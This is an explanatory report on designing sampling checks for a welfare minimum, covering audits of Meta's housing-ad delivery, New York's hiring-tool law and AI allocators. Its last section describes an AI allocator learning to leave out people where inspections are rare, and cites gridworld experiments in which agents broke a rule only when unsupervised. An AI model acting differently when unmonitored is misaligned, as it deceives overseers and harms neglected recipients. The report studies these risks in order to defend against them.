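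Some violations remain in this outcome because the inspector has no reason to keep checking people who always comply. A regulator can do better by announcing a random inspection plan and committing to it, even if the checks never find anything. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. It works if the announced chance of detection meets the penalty condition from earlier sections. The regulator publishes the probabilities but keeps the names of those selected secret until the checks begin.

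*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a limited number of inspections to use over several periods. If the inspector can commit to a random inspection plan, the other party acts legally as long as inspections remain. A home that knows the year's last inspection has passed loses this reason to comply, so a regulator should keep some inspections in reserve until the end of the year.

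### Pass marks that tolerate failures

Regulators often pass an agency even if some of the checked cases fail. Suppose the agency with 1,000 recipients passes if no more than ten people in a random sample of 200 (5 percent) are below the floor. If it leaves 30 people below the floor, the sample will include about six of them on average, and the agency will pass about 98 percent of the time. If the rule allowed no failures, the agency would fail about 99.9 percent of the time.

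A strategic agency can leave out as many people as the pass mark allows, and choose those who are most expensive to serve. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because the agency only needs to control how many people it leaves out.

A regulator may have good reason to tolerate one failure, since a nurse may fall ill on the morning of an inspection or the inspector may make a mistake. It can excuse that failure without announcing that everyone meets the minimum standard. In 299 checks, the 95 percent upper limit on the violation rate is 1 percent with no failures and about 1.6 percent with one. To rule out a rate of 1 percent or more while allowing one failure, the regulator would have to plan for 473 checks from the start. If it instead adds checks after a bad result until the average looks acceptable, it repeats the trick of the Massachusetts water systems described earlier.

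The IAEA's 1982 manual uses a sampling plan that allows no defects in the sample, because such a plan needs the fewest checks. If inspectors find a defect, they can calculate a follow-up sample to learn how far the problem extends.

### Imprecise checks and shallow shortfalls

A clean sample proves less when inspectors miss some violations. With 95 percent confidence, 299 clean checks rule out a violation rate of 1 percent or higher if inspectors notice every violation, but only 2 percent or higher if they notice half. Guidance from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) includes the "efficacy of detection" among the factors plant inspectors should consider when they plan a sample.

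Checks are least reliable just below the floor. Suppose the floor is ten units of care and an inspector's estimates of what each person received have a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 1.5 units. If the inspector reported everyone with an estimate below ten, half of the people who received exactly ten would be wrongly reported. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes the IAEA's solution, which is to flag an item only if its measurement is more than three standard deviations from the declared amount. In this example, the inspector would report only people with estimates below 5.5 units. That would reduce false alarms to about one in 740 for people who received exactly ten units, but most people who received nine would escape notice.

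This changes which violations are easiest to hide. Suppose an agency withholds 100 units in total from its 1,000 recipients, and the regulator checks 200 recipients at random.

| How the agency withholds 100 units | Chance of detection with exact checks | Chance of detection with imprecise checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people lose 10 units each | 89 percent | 89 percent |
| 20 people lose 5 units each | 99 percent | 93 percent |
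| 50 people lose 2 units each | Over 99.9 percent | 38 percent |
| 100 people lose 1 unit each | Over 99.9 percent | 18 percent |

The agency does best to concentrate the loss on a few people when checks are exact, because fewer of them can turn up in the sample, but to take a little from many when checks are imprecise. A regulator that quoted a detection probability of 89 percent for the imprecise checks would be assuming that the agency had chosen the wrong strategy. IAEA analysts calculate the detection probability for a range of strategies and report the lowest.

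The remedy is to combine many rough checks with a few precise ones. Thirty exact checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100 people who lost a single unit, and a 79 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50 who lost two. Nuclear inspectors do something similar. According to NEI Magazine, measurements that leave the material intact have an uncertainty of about 1 to 10 percent, while laboratory analysis of samples usually achieves 0.1 to 1 percent. In home care, a regulator could telephone 200 recipients to ask whether anyone came, and check visit times against electronic door records for 30 of them.

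Measurement error also makes it riskier to plan each group's sample separately. In a made-up but realistic example from Bevill and colleagues, a state can take uranium from three groups of cylinders at an enrichment plant. Its best plan is to take a fifth of what it needs from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium. Inspectors would detect this only 11.2 percent of the time. An agency could likewise spread small shortfalls across several regions, so its regulator should calculate the chance of detection for all of them together.

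### Samples that target risk

Regulators often prefer to check the cases most likely to fail. This finds more violations per check and spares people who are probably complying. But *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, one of the International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures, classes targeted sampling as not statistically based, because cases chosen for their high risk can't represent the rest.

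Suppose 100 of the agency's 1,000 recipients are at high risk, and 30 of them are below the minimum standard. Another 18 of the 900 at low risk are also below it, so the true total is 48, or 4.8 percent. If the regulator checks a simple random sample of 100 recipients, it will find about five violations. If it checks all the high-risk recipients instead, it will find 30 but learn nothing about the other 900, so for all it knows the total could be anywhere from 30 to 930.

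It can get most of both benefits by dividing the checks. Say it picks 50 of the high-risk people and 50 of the low-risk people at random. A high-risk person has a one-in-two chance of selection and a low-risk person a one-in-18 chance. On average the regulator finds 15 violations in the first group and one in the second. Each violation then counts for as many people as the selection chance implies:

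15 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 48.

The regulator has found 16 violations, more than three times as many as with simple random sampling, and its weighted estimate of the total is correct on average. The unweighted failure rate, 16 out of 100, would have been far too high.

Horvitz–Thompson weighting divides each result by that case's chance of selection, so it can't work if that chance is zero or unknown. The regulator has to record the chances when it draws the sample, and inspectors must not swap cases on the day.

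The estimate is correct only on average. About 35 percent of the time, the 50 low-risk checks find no violations, and the estimate drops to about 30. But about 50 low-risk people could be below the floor and a clean result would still not be very surprising. A regulator that wants to make a strong claim about the low-risk group still has to check many of its members.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people underpay, and separately audits returns it suspects of underpayment. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one programme could do both jobs. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but substantially biased the estimates for the whole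 population. Adding a few random audits greatly reduced the bias but didn't guarantee that it was gone.

Henderson and colleagues then tried a method that selects riskier returns more often but keeps each return's chance of selection known. It recovered about as much money as the other approaches and gave unbiased estimates, although they varied more between samples. The IRS also uses its random audits to discover new kinds of noncompliance. A welfare regulator needs some random checks for the same reason, since a risk score based on past violations may be low for people the agency has only recently begun to neglect.

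## Two audited allocation systems: housing advertisements and hiring tools

Anyone who plans a sample has to decide what counts as a case and which cases to leave out. Regulators have made these decisions in public for the automated system that Meta uses to choose who sees housing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and for the software that employers in New York City use to screen job applicants.

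Neither housing advertising systems nor hiring tools have to meet a welfare floor. The checks on them compare how groups fare, mainly by race and sex, and an allocator can treat two groups equally while giving everyone in both too little. These systems are useful examples because their checking rules are public, so readers can work out which bad results would go uncounted. The next section covers checks designed for floors on AI allocators.

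### How Meta changes an advertisement's audience

The US Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022. According to the department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that the algorithms used to determine who saw housing advertisements relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which it launched for housing advertisements in January 2023. According to the department, court oversight was to run through June 27, 2026.

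Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the system works. Whenever Meta has a chance to show somebody an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisements aimed at that person. Each one's score is

bid × estimated chance that the person responds + quality score.

The Variance Reduction System multiplies an advertisement's bid. For example, suppose a landlord's advertisement has a bid of 10, a 0.05 chance of a response and a quality score of 0.2. Its total score is 10 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.7, so it loses to a rival that scores 0.8. If too few men have seen the advertisement so far, the system might raise the bid to 13 for someone whose profile resembles those of the men who have not seen it. The score is then 0.85 and the advertisement wins. The system works from a numerical summary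 of the person and the latest measurement of who has seen the advertisement. It does not receive the person's own race or sex.

### The measure of variance

Each advertisement is one case. For each group, Meta compares the share of the advertisement's impressions that went to the group with the share that it treats as the group's due. (An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person.) The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

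variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|.

Suppose women's eligible share is 55 percent and men's is 45 percent, but women receive 70 percent of the impressions and men receive 30 percent. The variance is ½ × (15 + 15), or 15 percent. This is the proportion of impressions that would have to move from women to men for the two sets of shares to match.

The eligible share is calculated from the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of advertisements they saw. If women make up half of those people but see 60 percent of the advertisements, their eligible share is 60 percent. People who rarely log in therefore count for little, and people who have been away for a month don't count at all.

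The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements with a variance of at most 10 percent or 5 percent. It sets separate targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions and for those with more than 1,000. The consulting firm Guidehouse reviews Meta's compliance, and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024.

| Variance | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
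|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 percent or less | 90.2 percent | 93.7 percent | 91.7 percent | 95.1 percent |
| Sex, 5 percent or less | 78.3 percent | 86.3 percent | 84.5 percent | 89.0 percent |
| Estimated race, 10 percent or less | 80.1 percent | 83.8 percent | 81.0 percent | 85.5 percent |
| Estimated race, 5 percent or less | 56.8 percent | 64.0 percent | 61.0 percent | 68.8 percent |

Meta met every target. Both the targets and the results rose in stages during 2023. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) covers the first reporting period, when 75.6 percent of advertisements with at least 300 impressions had a racial variance of 10 percent or less.

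Like the pass marks in the last section, these targets tolerate failures. Nearly 20 percent of advertisements may exceed the 10 percent threshold for race, and the targets don't limit how far they exceed it, so a variance of 50 percent counts the same as one of 11 percent.

Coverage also counts an advertisement shown 1,000 times the same as one shown a million times. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms as a stand-in for housing ones. If Meta let the 19 percent of advertisements with the most impressions fail, 78.9 percent of all impressions would escape the adjustment, compared with 19 percent if the failures were random.

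This calculation shows what the targets allow Meta to do, and Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta has done it. The results in the table are weak evidence against it, since advertisements with over 1,000 impressions passed slightly more often than the wider group, but 1,000 impressions is a small campaign. To settle the question, Guidehouse would have to compare the sizes of the advertisements that passed and failed, as Imana and colleagues recommend.

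### Advertisements with fewer than 300 impressions

An advertisement shown fewer than 300 times doesn't count towards any target. A minimum makes statistical sense, as it did for small groups of pupils in schools. Suppose Meta showed an advertisement entirely at random to an audience of equal numbers of men and women. The variance would exceed 10 percent by chance about a quarter of the time with 20 impressions, but less than once in 1,000 times with 300.

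In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights explains that the system starts measuring once a "large enough group of people" has seen the advertisement. A very small campaign may therefore end before any correction begins.

Neither Guidehouse's reports nor the outside evaluation shows how evenly Meta delivers these small advertisements. Meta's reports to Guidehouse leave them out, and every advertisement that Imana and colleagues tested received at least 1,100 impressions. There is therefore no evidence that delivery is less even below the threshold than above it, or that it became less even after the settlement.

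Other gaps in coverage matter less. The system applies to advertisements that the advertiser labels as housing, so it could miss unlabelled ones, although Meta looks for these and must report how many errors it finds in a sample. In 2023, the figures covered only advertisements that started and finished within the same four-month reporting period, which excluded long-running campaigns. Since 2024, Meta has counted each advertisement in the period when it finishes.

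### What the reviewer checked and what it took from Meta

Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every housing advertisement in the data and then the coverage. Its figures matched Meta's exactly. This rules out an arithmetical error, but Meta supplied the inputs, which were the number of impressions each group received and the number used to calculate each group's eligible share. Guidehouse did not have records of individual users or impressions.

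To test the steps before that, Guidehouse invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing advertisements. Meta ran this data through its process, and Guidehouse compared the output with its own calculations. Meta calculates the eligible share from a sample of the eligible audience. It aims for 6,000 users per advertisement, or everyone if the audience is smaller. Guidehouse concluded that Meta's method of sampling users was consistent with random selection.

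Guidehouse considers any sample above 385 users large enough, because the margin of error is then 5 percentage points or less. This is lenient, since a 5-point error is as large as the stricter variance threshold. With 6,000 users, the margin is about 1.3 points, and very few samples fell far short of the requested size. When Guidehouse treated all the badly undersampled advertisements as failures, coverage fell by at most 0.1 points.

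Guidehouse did the same for people whom Meta could not classify. Meta doesn't record race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas. It makes no estimate for people in areas with fewer than 100 adults, so the race figures exclude their impressions. Guidehouse found that for 1.67 percent of advertisements, the impression counts for sex and race differed by more than 20 percent. It assumed that all of these advertisements had failed, along with a smaller group with a similar mismatch in the figures for eligible shares. Under this assumption, coverage for race at the 10 percent threshold fell from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target of 80.1 percent.

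This is a sound way to handle gaps in data because it assumes the worst about every doubtful case. But it covers only the advertisements with a visible mismatch. Small rural communities could see few of the advertisements aimed at them without affecting the racial figures.

Meta also adds random noise to the racial counts to protect privacy. In the first review, this noise made Meta's results look worse. With the invented data, coverage at the 5 percent threshold was 54.2 percent without noise and averaged 32.9 percent with it. Guidehouse later noted that the noise can lower the measured variance for advertisements with few impressions.

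According to Imana and colleagues, Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays for its work, subject to the Justice Department's consent. The auditors in Gujarat also depended on the firms they checked, and many of those auditors lied. No one has accused Guidehouse of lying, and its calculations are public. Its main limitation is that it doesn't run test advertisements, so it can't tell whether Meta's counts match what users saw.

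### Running the same advertisement with and without the system

Imana and colleagues ran test advertisements without special access to Meta's data. They bought each advertisement twice and labelled only one copy as housing, which switches the system on for that copy. They advertised other things, such as golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing advertisements.

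The researchers tested six advertisements for both race and sex on each of three audiences, for a total of 36 pairs. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Each audience had 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advertisement, so the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and inferred race from location.

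| Outcome | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Racial variance above 10 percent | 18 of 18 advertisements | 0 of 18 |
| Racial variance below 5 percent | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Average number of people reached | | 9.8 percent fewer |
| Average cost of reaching 1,000 people | | 12.0 percent higher |

The system clearly reduced racial variance. Its effect on sex variance was harder to see, because that variance was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 advertisements with the system off.

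One weakness is that the researchers did not know the eligible shares. They estimated them from the average results of the advertisements with the system on, so those advertisements look accurate partly because the estimate was based on them. But the researchers also checked how many people in each group Meta had matched to real accounts. By that count, the audience was 43 percent Black, almost the same as the 42 percent they had assumed, so the estimate is probably sound.

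The two copies of an advertisement also went to different people so that the copies would not bid against each other. Competition with other advertisers could therefore explain some of the difference within any one pair.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement's targets do not cover. Imana and colleagues tested this extension with the advertisement for the hair product, which they expected to reach mostly Black women. With the system off, 60 to 65 percent of the users who saw the advertisement were Black. The share fell to 43 or 44 percent when they labelled the advertisement as housing, but only to 55 to 60 percent when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, and the variance stayed above 10 percent.

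The evidence is limited to a single advertisement shown to three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applies a weaker correction where nobody checks the result. The advertisements labelled as jobs or credit were no further from the eligible shares than those run with the system off, so the evidence does not suggest displacement.

### Meeting the targets by showing advertisements to fewer people

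*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the non-profit Upturn based on this evaluation, points out that Meta can meet its targets by "leveling down". Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and Meta shows an advertisement once each to 600 men and 400 women. The variance is 10 percent. Meta could reduce it to zero by reaching another 200 women or by dropping 200 men. In the second case no woman is better off and 200 men miss the advertisement, but the compliance figures are the same as in the first.

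Something like this happened in the tests of the hair product. In four of the six comparisons, turning on the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups.

A related problem is that the targets are measured in impressions, not people. Ebadolahi and Imana et al. give the example of an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, which has a variance of zero. Setting a minimum number of people to be reached in each group would expose both problems, because the numbers reached would fall or stay low whatever the ratio between them.

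Balancing delivery doesn't seem to require a loss of reach. Imana and colleagues split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign with the system on. Advertisers often can't do this because they don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could use the estimates it already makes.

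Meta's own account is more favourable. Austin describes the system as a way to make the actual audience more closely resemble the eligible one while protecting users' privacy. He notes that methods for making algorithms fair are still developing across the industry, and argues that Meta could not wait for agreement on them. The outside tests support his central point, since the system brought the racial balance within the agreed limits. He does not discuss how the system affects the total number of people reached or the cost to advertisers, and the settlement doesn't require Meta to report either.

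### New York City's yearly bias audit

The settlement with Meta sets targets for results, while New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied to hiring tools since July 5, 2023, mainly requires disclosure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and the employer has given certain notices to candidates or employees. None of these conditions sets a minimum score, so a tool with very unequal results can satisfy the law.

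The auditor, who must be independent, calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate. For example, if a tool selects 20 percent of men and 16 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on this calculation, argues that the method can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview.

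The law also leaves open how much of the hiring process the audit should cover. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that an auditor could examine either the tool alone or the whole decision it feeds into. An audit of the tool alone would miss any bias in how recruiters use its recommendations.

### Groups below 2 percent of the data

The city's rules allow an auditor to leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The auditor must give a reason and still publish the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

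This resembles the minimum group sizes for schools, but the city uses a percentage where the states used a number of pupils. In an audit of 1,000 applicants, a group of 15 falls below 2 percent, and selecting one more of them would raise its selection rate by nearly 7 percentage points, so caution about its ratio makes sense. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,500 also falls below 2 percent but is large enough for a reliable ratio.

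Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list "demographic inclusiveness" and data reliability among the challenges they met. Both work for a firm that sells software for these audits, so they have first-hand experience of the difficulties but also a commercial interest in how cities write such laws.

### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

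A bigger gap arises before any audit starts, because in practice the employer makes the first judgement about whether the law covers its tool. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes the law's definition, which covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer whose recruiters also read every application might decide that the tool only informs them, and so avoid paying for an audit and publishing an unflattering ratio.

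The employer therefore controls whether its tool is in the sampling frame. If a company's website shows no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the company doesn't use such a tool, uses one that it considers exempt, or is breaking the law.

This makes low counts of published audits hard to interpret. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits linked to the law that were published in its first six months. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from this count without knowing how many employers use a covered tool, although 19 seems very few for a city of New York's size.

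### The State Comptroller's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of its enforcement. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 might have a lawful explanation, but the gap is still much wider than the one between official inspectors and covert shoppers in Chile's fish markets.

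DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective" and mentions poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

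Fines start at $500 for a first violation and increase for later ones, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). Publishing a poor audit draws attention to an employer that would be harder to find if it published nothing. Unless the city looks for employers that haven't published audits, the law gives the least scrupulous ones a reason not to publish. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, which RiskTemplate describes as a push towards more proactive enforcement.

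### If results got worse in the uncounted cases

If Meta's delivery of advertisements with fewer than 300 impressions became much more unequal next year, all eight coverage figures would stay the same, and Guidehouse would have no data with which to detect the change. The figures would also stay the same if the variance for advertisements that already fail the 10 percent threshold rose from 11 percent to 40 percent.

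Guidehouse would detect a fall in coverage if advertisements that now pass began to fail. But based on the 2024 results for advertisements with at least 300 impressions, racial coverage at the 10 percent threshold could fall by 3.7 percentage points before Meta missed its target. Meta could also reach 10 percent fewer people in every group without changing the variance.

New York's rules would do better for a small group of applicants when the tool is audited. Suppose the group makes up 1 percent of 20,000 applicants, and its selection rate falls from 20 percent to 5 percent while the most-selected group's rate stays at 20 percent. The auditor may omit the ratio between the two rates, but anyone can calculate from the published rates that it is 0.25. If the employer has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, it would publish no rates. The city would then have to investigate on its own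 initiative or hear from an applicant who somehow knew about the tool.

Detecting displacement would also require measurements of the uncounted cases from before the checks began. It is too late to collect those for the 2022 settlement, but outsiders could still test whether small advertisements are now less balanced than large ones. In the tests by Imana and colleagues, $20 bought about 1,500 impressions, so $3 should buy roughly 225. Each small advertisement would give a noisy result, so researchers would need to run many.

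For hiring, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The study could provide some of the missing evidence if it includes tools that employers have never had audited.

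## Checking a floor when an AI system allocates

A public agency that uses an AI system to divide up home care might have to ensure that each person receives a minimum, unlike Meta or New York's employers. Suppose the agency with 1,000 recipients uses a program that learns from past records how many units of help to assign to each person. Even if nobody designs the program to deceive inspectors or tells it where they go, it could learn to leave people below the floor where checks are rare.

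### How training can concentrate shortfalls

Training adjusts the program towards assignments that scored well in the past. Suppose the score is the agency's objective from earlier sections, in which the agency gains 20 by leaving a recipient with nothing and loses 200 if a check finds the shortfall. Suppose 300 recipients live in the town where the inspectors have their office, and the other 700 live in the countryside.

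| | Town | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 300 | 700 |
| Checks last year | 180 | 20 |
| Chance of a check | 60 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Gain from leaving one person out | 20 | 20 |
| Average penalty for leaving one person out | 120 | 5.7 |

If the records include people in both places who got nothing, the program will learn that neglect scored badly in town and well in the country, so it will serve the 300 people in town and leave out the 700 in the country. If inspectors keep choosing cases as they did before, 180 of the next 200 checks will find no shortfall, and the regulator will report 90 percent compliance when the true figure is 30 percent.

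No one at the agency had to choose this result or even notice the inspectors' habits. Deleting addresses from the records may not prevent it, because the name of a person's doctor could reveal almost as much. A regulator that has to prove intent would struggle, since no one may have intended the result.

The argument holds only if the score counts the savings from unchecked people but not their shortfalls, and something in the records predicts who will be checked. Random checks remove the second condition. In the earlier example, 200 random checks are enough to protect all 1,000 recipients.

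The agency can remove the first condition for shortfalls in what the program assigns. It knows how many units the program assigned to each person, even without an inspection, so it can subtract 200 from the program's score for every assignment below ten units. An agency that wants to meet the floor should do this anyway. A regulator that doubts the agency's motives would need the power to examine how the agency scores its program.

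### Experiments with an absent supervisor

No published experiment seems to have tested this argument about incentives on a system that allocates welfare, but researchers have tested the mechanism in simple simulated worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes one in which a program moves across a small grid and scores higher by reaching a goal quickly. A shortcut crosses a forbidden square. A supervisor is present in half of the rounds, and the program loses 30 points for stepping on the square only in those rounds.

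The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps each, in 20 separate runs, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, which earned the most reward but was not what the designers wanted. The program could see whether the supervisor was there, while a welfare allocator would have to infer the chance of a check from people's records.

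A similar experiment in *Parenting* (2019) had a much better result. The program learned from human feedback on actions that a supervisor saw, and got no training signal for actions nobody saw. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the program still behaved correctly in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four.

The results probably differ because the programs learned different things from unsupervised actions. In the 2017 experiment, an unseen shortcut earned a reward. In the 2019 experiment it earned nothing, so the program carried over what it had learned under supervision. An agency could copy this by training only on checked recipients. Leaving out a checked person gains 20 and loses 200 in both town and country, so the program would learn to serve people in both places.

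That works only if unchecked people resemble checked ones. For example, ten units may be enough in town but not in the country, where carers spend part of each visit travelling. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) shows that a learning program can wrongly extend rewards from monitored situations to unmonitored ones. The researchers reduced unsafe behaviour by making the program cautious where it is uncertain about rewards.

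*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a program that can go left, up or right but can never observe what happens on the left. The program assumes the worst and avoids going left, even if the left is harmless. An allocator built this way might avoid serving people whose outcomes nobody can observe. It should instead assume the worst about what happens to them if they are not served.

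### What a complete log can check

Software makes one part of the regulator's job much easier. If the agency logs every decision, the regulator can compare all 1,000 assignments with the floor in a few seconds and would find the 700 people with nothing without sampling.

The regulator can also rerun old decisions if the agency has kept the version of the program it used, the input data and any random numbers. For instance, the regulator could change a rural address to a town address and leave everything else the same. If the assignment rises from zero to ten units, location affected the decision. The regulator can't rerun a manager's decisions this way, because the manager may not remember the case or may give a different answer when asked again.

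A null result is less informative, because the doctor's name may still identify the person as living in the country. It's safer to estimate everyone's chance of a check from past inspections and see whether people with a low chance get less. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests going further and penalising a program during training for any statistical link between its actions and the presence of supervision. This penalty alone would not enforce a floor, because a program that gives everybody nothing shows no such link.

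### What the log leaves out

A log shows what the program assigned, which may differ from what people received. If the program assigns ten units to each of 1,000 recipients but contractors skip every visit to 40 of them, the log will still show full compliance. Even when carers arrive, they may leave after five minutes or be unable to give the kind of help the person needs.

The log can also contain false information about need. If the floor is higher for people who can't wash themselves, wrongly recording that someone can lowers that person's floor. Rerunning the decision would repeat the error. An applicant whom an earlier program wrongly turned away may not appear in the log.

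Checking every assignment could move shortfalls to delivery. An agency that can no longer assign six units might assign ten and hire a cheaper contractor that delivers only six. The regulator still has to sample what people received, and the earlier results on clean samples apply fully to those checks.

### Choosing whom to check

The regulator should begin with a list of everyone entitled to the floor, drawn up without the agency's help. Hospitals, doctors and housing offices may have records of people the agency has missed. Combining these records takes work and creates a sensitive file on people who are ill or poor. The regulator can reduce the privacy risk by having a separate body match the records and pass on only the names the agency doesn't have. Some people will still be missing, especially those who have no contact with any public service.

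Next, everyone on the list needs a minimum chance of being checked. Under the deterrence condition, that minimum is 10 percent for this agency. Meeting it uses 100 of the regulator's 200 checks and leaves 100 for people the regulator considers at high risk.

Spreading checks across all recipients takes longer than checking only the people who are easiest to reach. If a check takes half an hour in town and four hours in the country, 100 checks in town take 50 hours. If the same 100 checks were spread evenly over all recipients, 30 would be in town and 70 in the country, and they would take 295 hours. A 10 percent chance of a check also does little about accidental shortfalls, since nine out of ten would go unnoticed.

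The regulator should draw the names only after the agency has fixed its decisions. Before the lottery, the agency could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the month's assignments, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered it. This stops the agency from adjusting assignments to suit the sample, but it makes honest mistakes harder to correct, so the rules need a way to record corrections openly.

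Even when the assignments are fixed, carers can give extra attention to the people being checked if the regulator draws their names at the start of the month and the names leak. Drawing the names at the end of the month and asking about visits that should already have happened is better, although the regulator then can't observe care in progress and some recipients won't remember the visits.

### Measuring what people received

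Somebody other than the agency or its contractors should measure the outcome, for the same reason that Gujarat's plants should not have chosen their own auditors. They might telephone the person, visit the home or use a weight taken by the person's doctor. Independent visits are expensive, and some people will not want another stranger in the house. Electronic door records are cheaper, but they show only that somebody came, and they reveal when the house is empty.

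Complaints cost the regulator less, but they come mostly from people who are able to complain. *Recital 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), in the introduction to the EU's AI Act, lists illness, dependency and old age among the situations that essential public services cover. All three can make complaining harder.

An allocator that learns from complaints could make this worse. Suppose that recipients who get nothing complain half the time if they have relatives nearby, but only 2 percent of the time if they have dementia and live alone. If each complaint leads to the usual penalty of 200, the average penalty for neglect is 100 for the first group and 4 for the second. The gain from neglect is 20 for both groups, so training on those penalties would teach the program to leave out the people with dementia. Complaints are therefore useful alongside random checks but a poor replacement for them.

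When a check produces no answer, the regulator should count it as a failure until somebody shows otherwise, as with a blank day in a nursing home's records. Some well-served people will count as failures because they were out. Refusals are harder to classify, because counting them all as failures gives the agency a reason to pressure people into taking part. If 190 of 200 people are found to be above the floor, six can't be reached and four refuse, the regulator could report 190 passes, six failures and four unverified cases, but it should not leave out the last ten and report a pass rate of 100 percent.

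Finally, the regulator should compare checked people with unchecked ones, using data it already has for both, such as emergency hospital admissions. If it drew the names at random, the two groups should be alike apart from the effects of the check. A large difference would suggest that the names had leaked or that the agency had treated the sampled people differently once it knew who they were.

This comparison needs large numbers. If 5 percent of the 200 checked people and 8 percent of the 800 unchecked people went to hospital in an emergency, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The comparison also can't detect neglect that affects both groups equally, and it can't show that shortfalls moved to unchecked people without figures from before the checks began. Hospital records are private, so the regulator should ask for each group's totals, not individual files.

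### Searching many overlapping groups

Results for broad groups can hide where the shortfalls are. Suppose a town has 250 men and 250 women, and the countryside has the same numbers. If the agency serves only the town's men and the countryside's women, it serves half of all men, half of all women, half the town and half the countryside. The total still shows that 500 people are below the floor, but comparing men with women or town with countryside doesn't show that they are the town's women and the countryside's men.

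Checking every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, a group's definition can require a yes, require a no or ignore each one, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible definitions. Most of these groups would contain few or none of the 1,000 recipients.

Kearns and colleagues proved in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) that finding a badly treated group is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning. Weak agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts an outcome somewhat better than guessing, without assuming that any rule fits the data well. The two problems are connected because a rule that predicts whom the agency leaves out also describes a group that it treats badly.

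No efficient method is likely to solve every such problem, but ordinary machine-learning methods often do well in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a training method Kearns and colleagues developed, in which one program makes decisions and another searches for the group those decisions treat worst. The review also cites later experiments in which common methods for making algorithms fair passed the tests for broad groups but often failed them for groups defined by combinations of characteristics.

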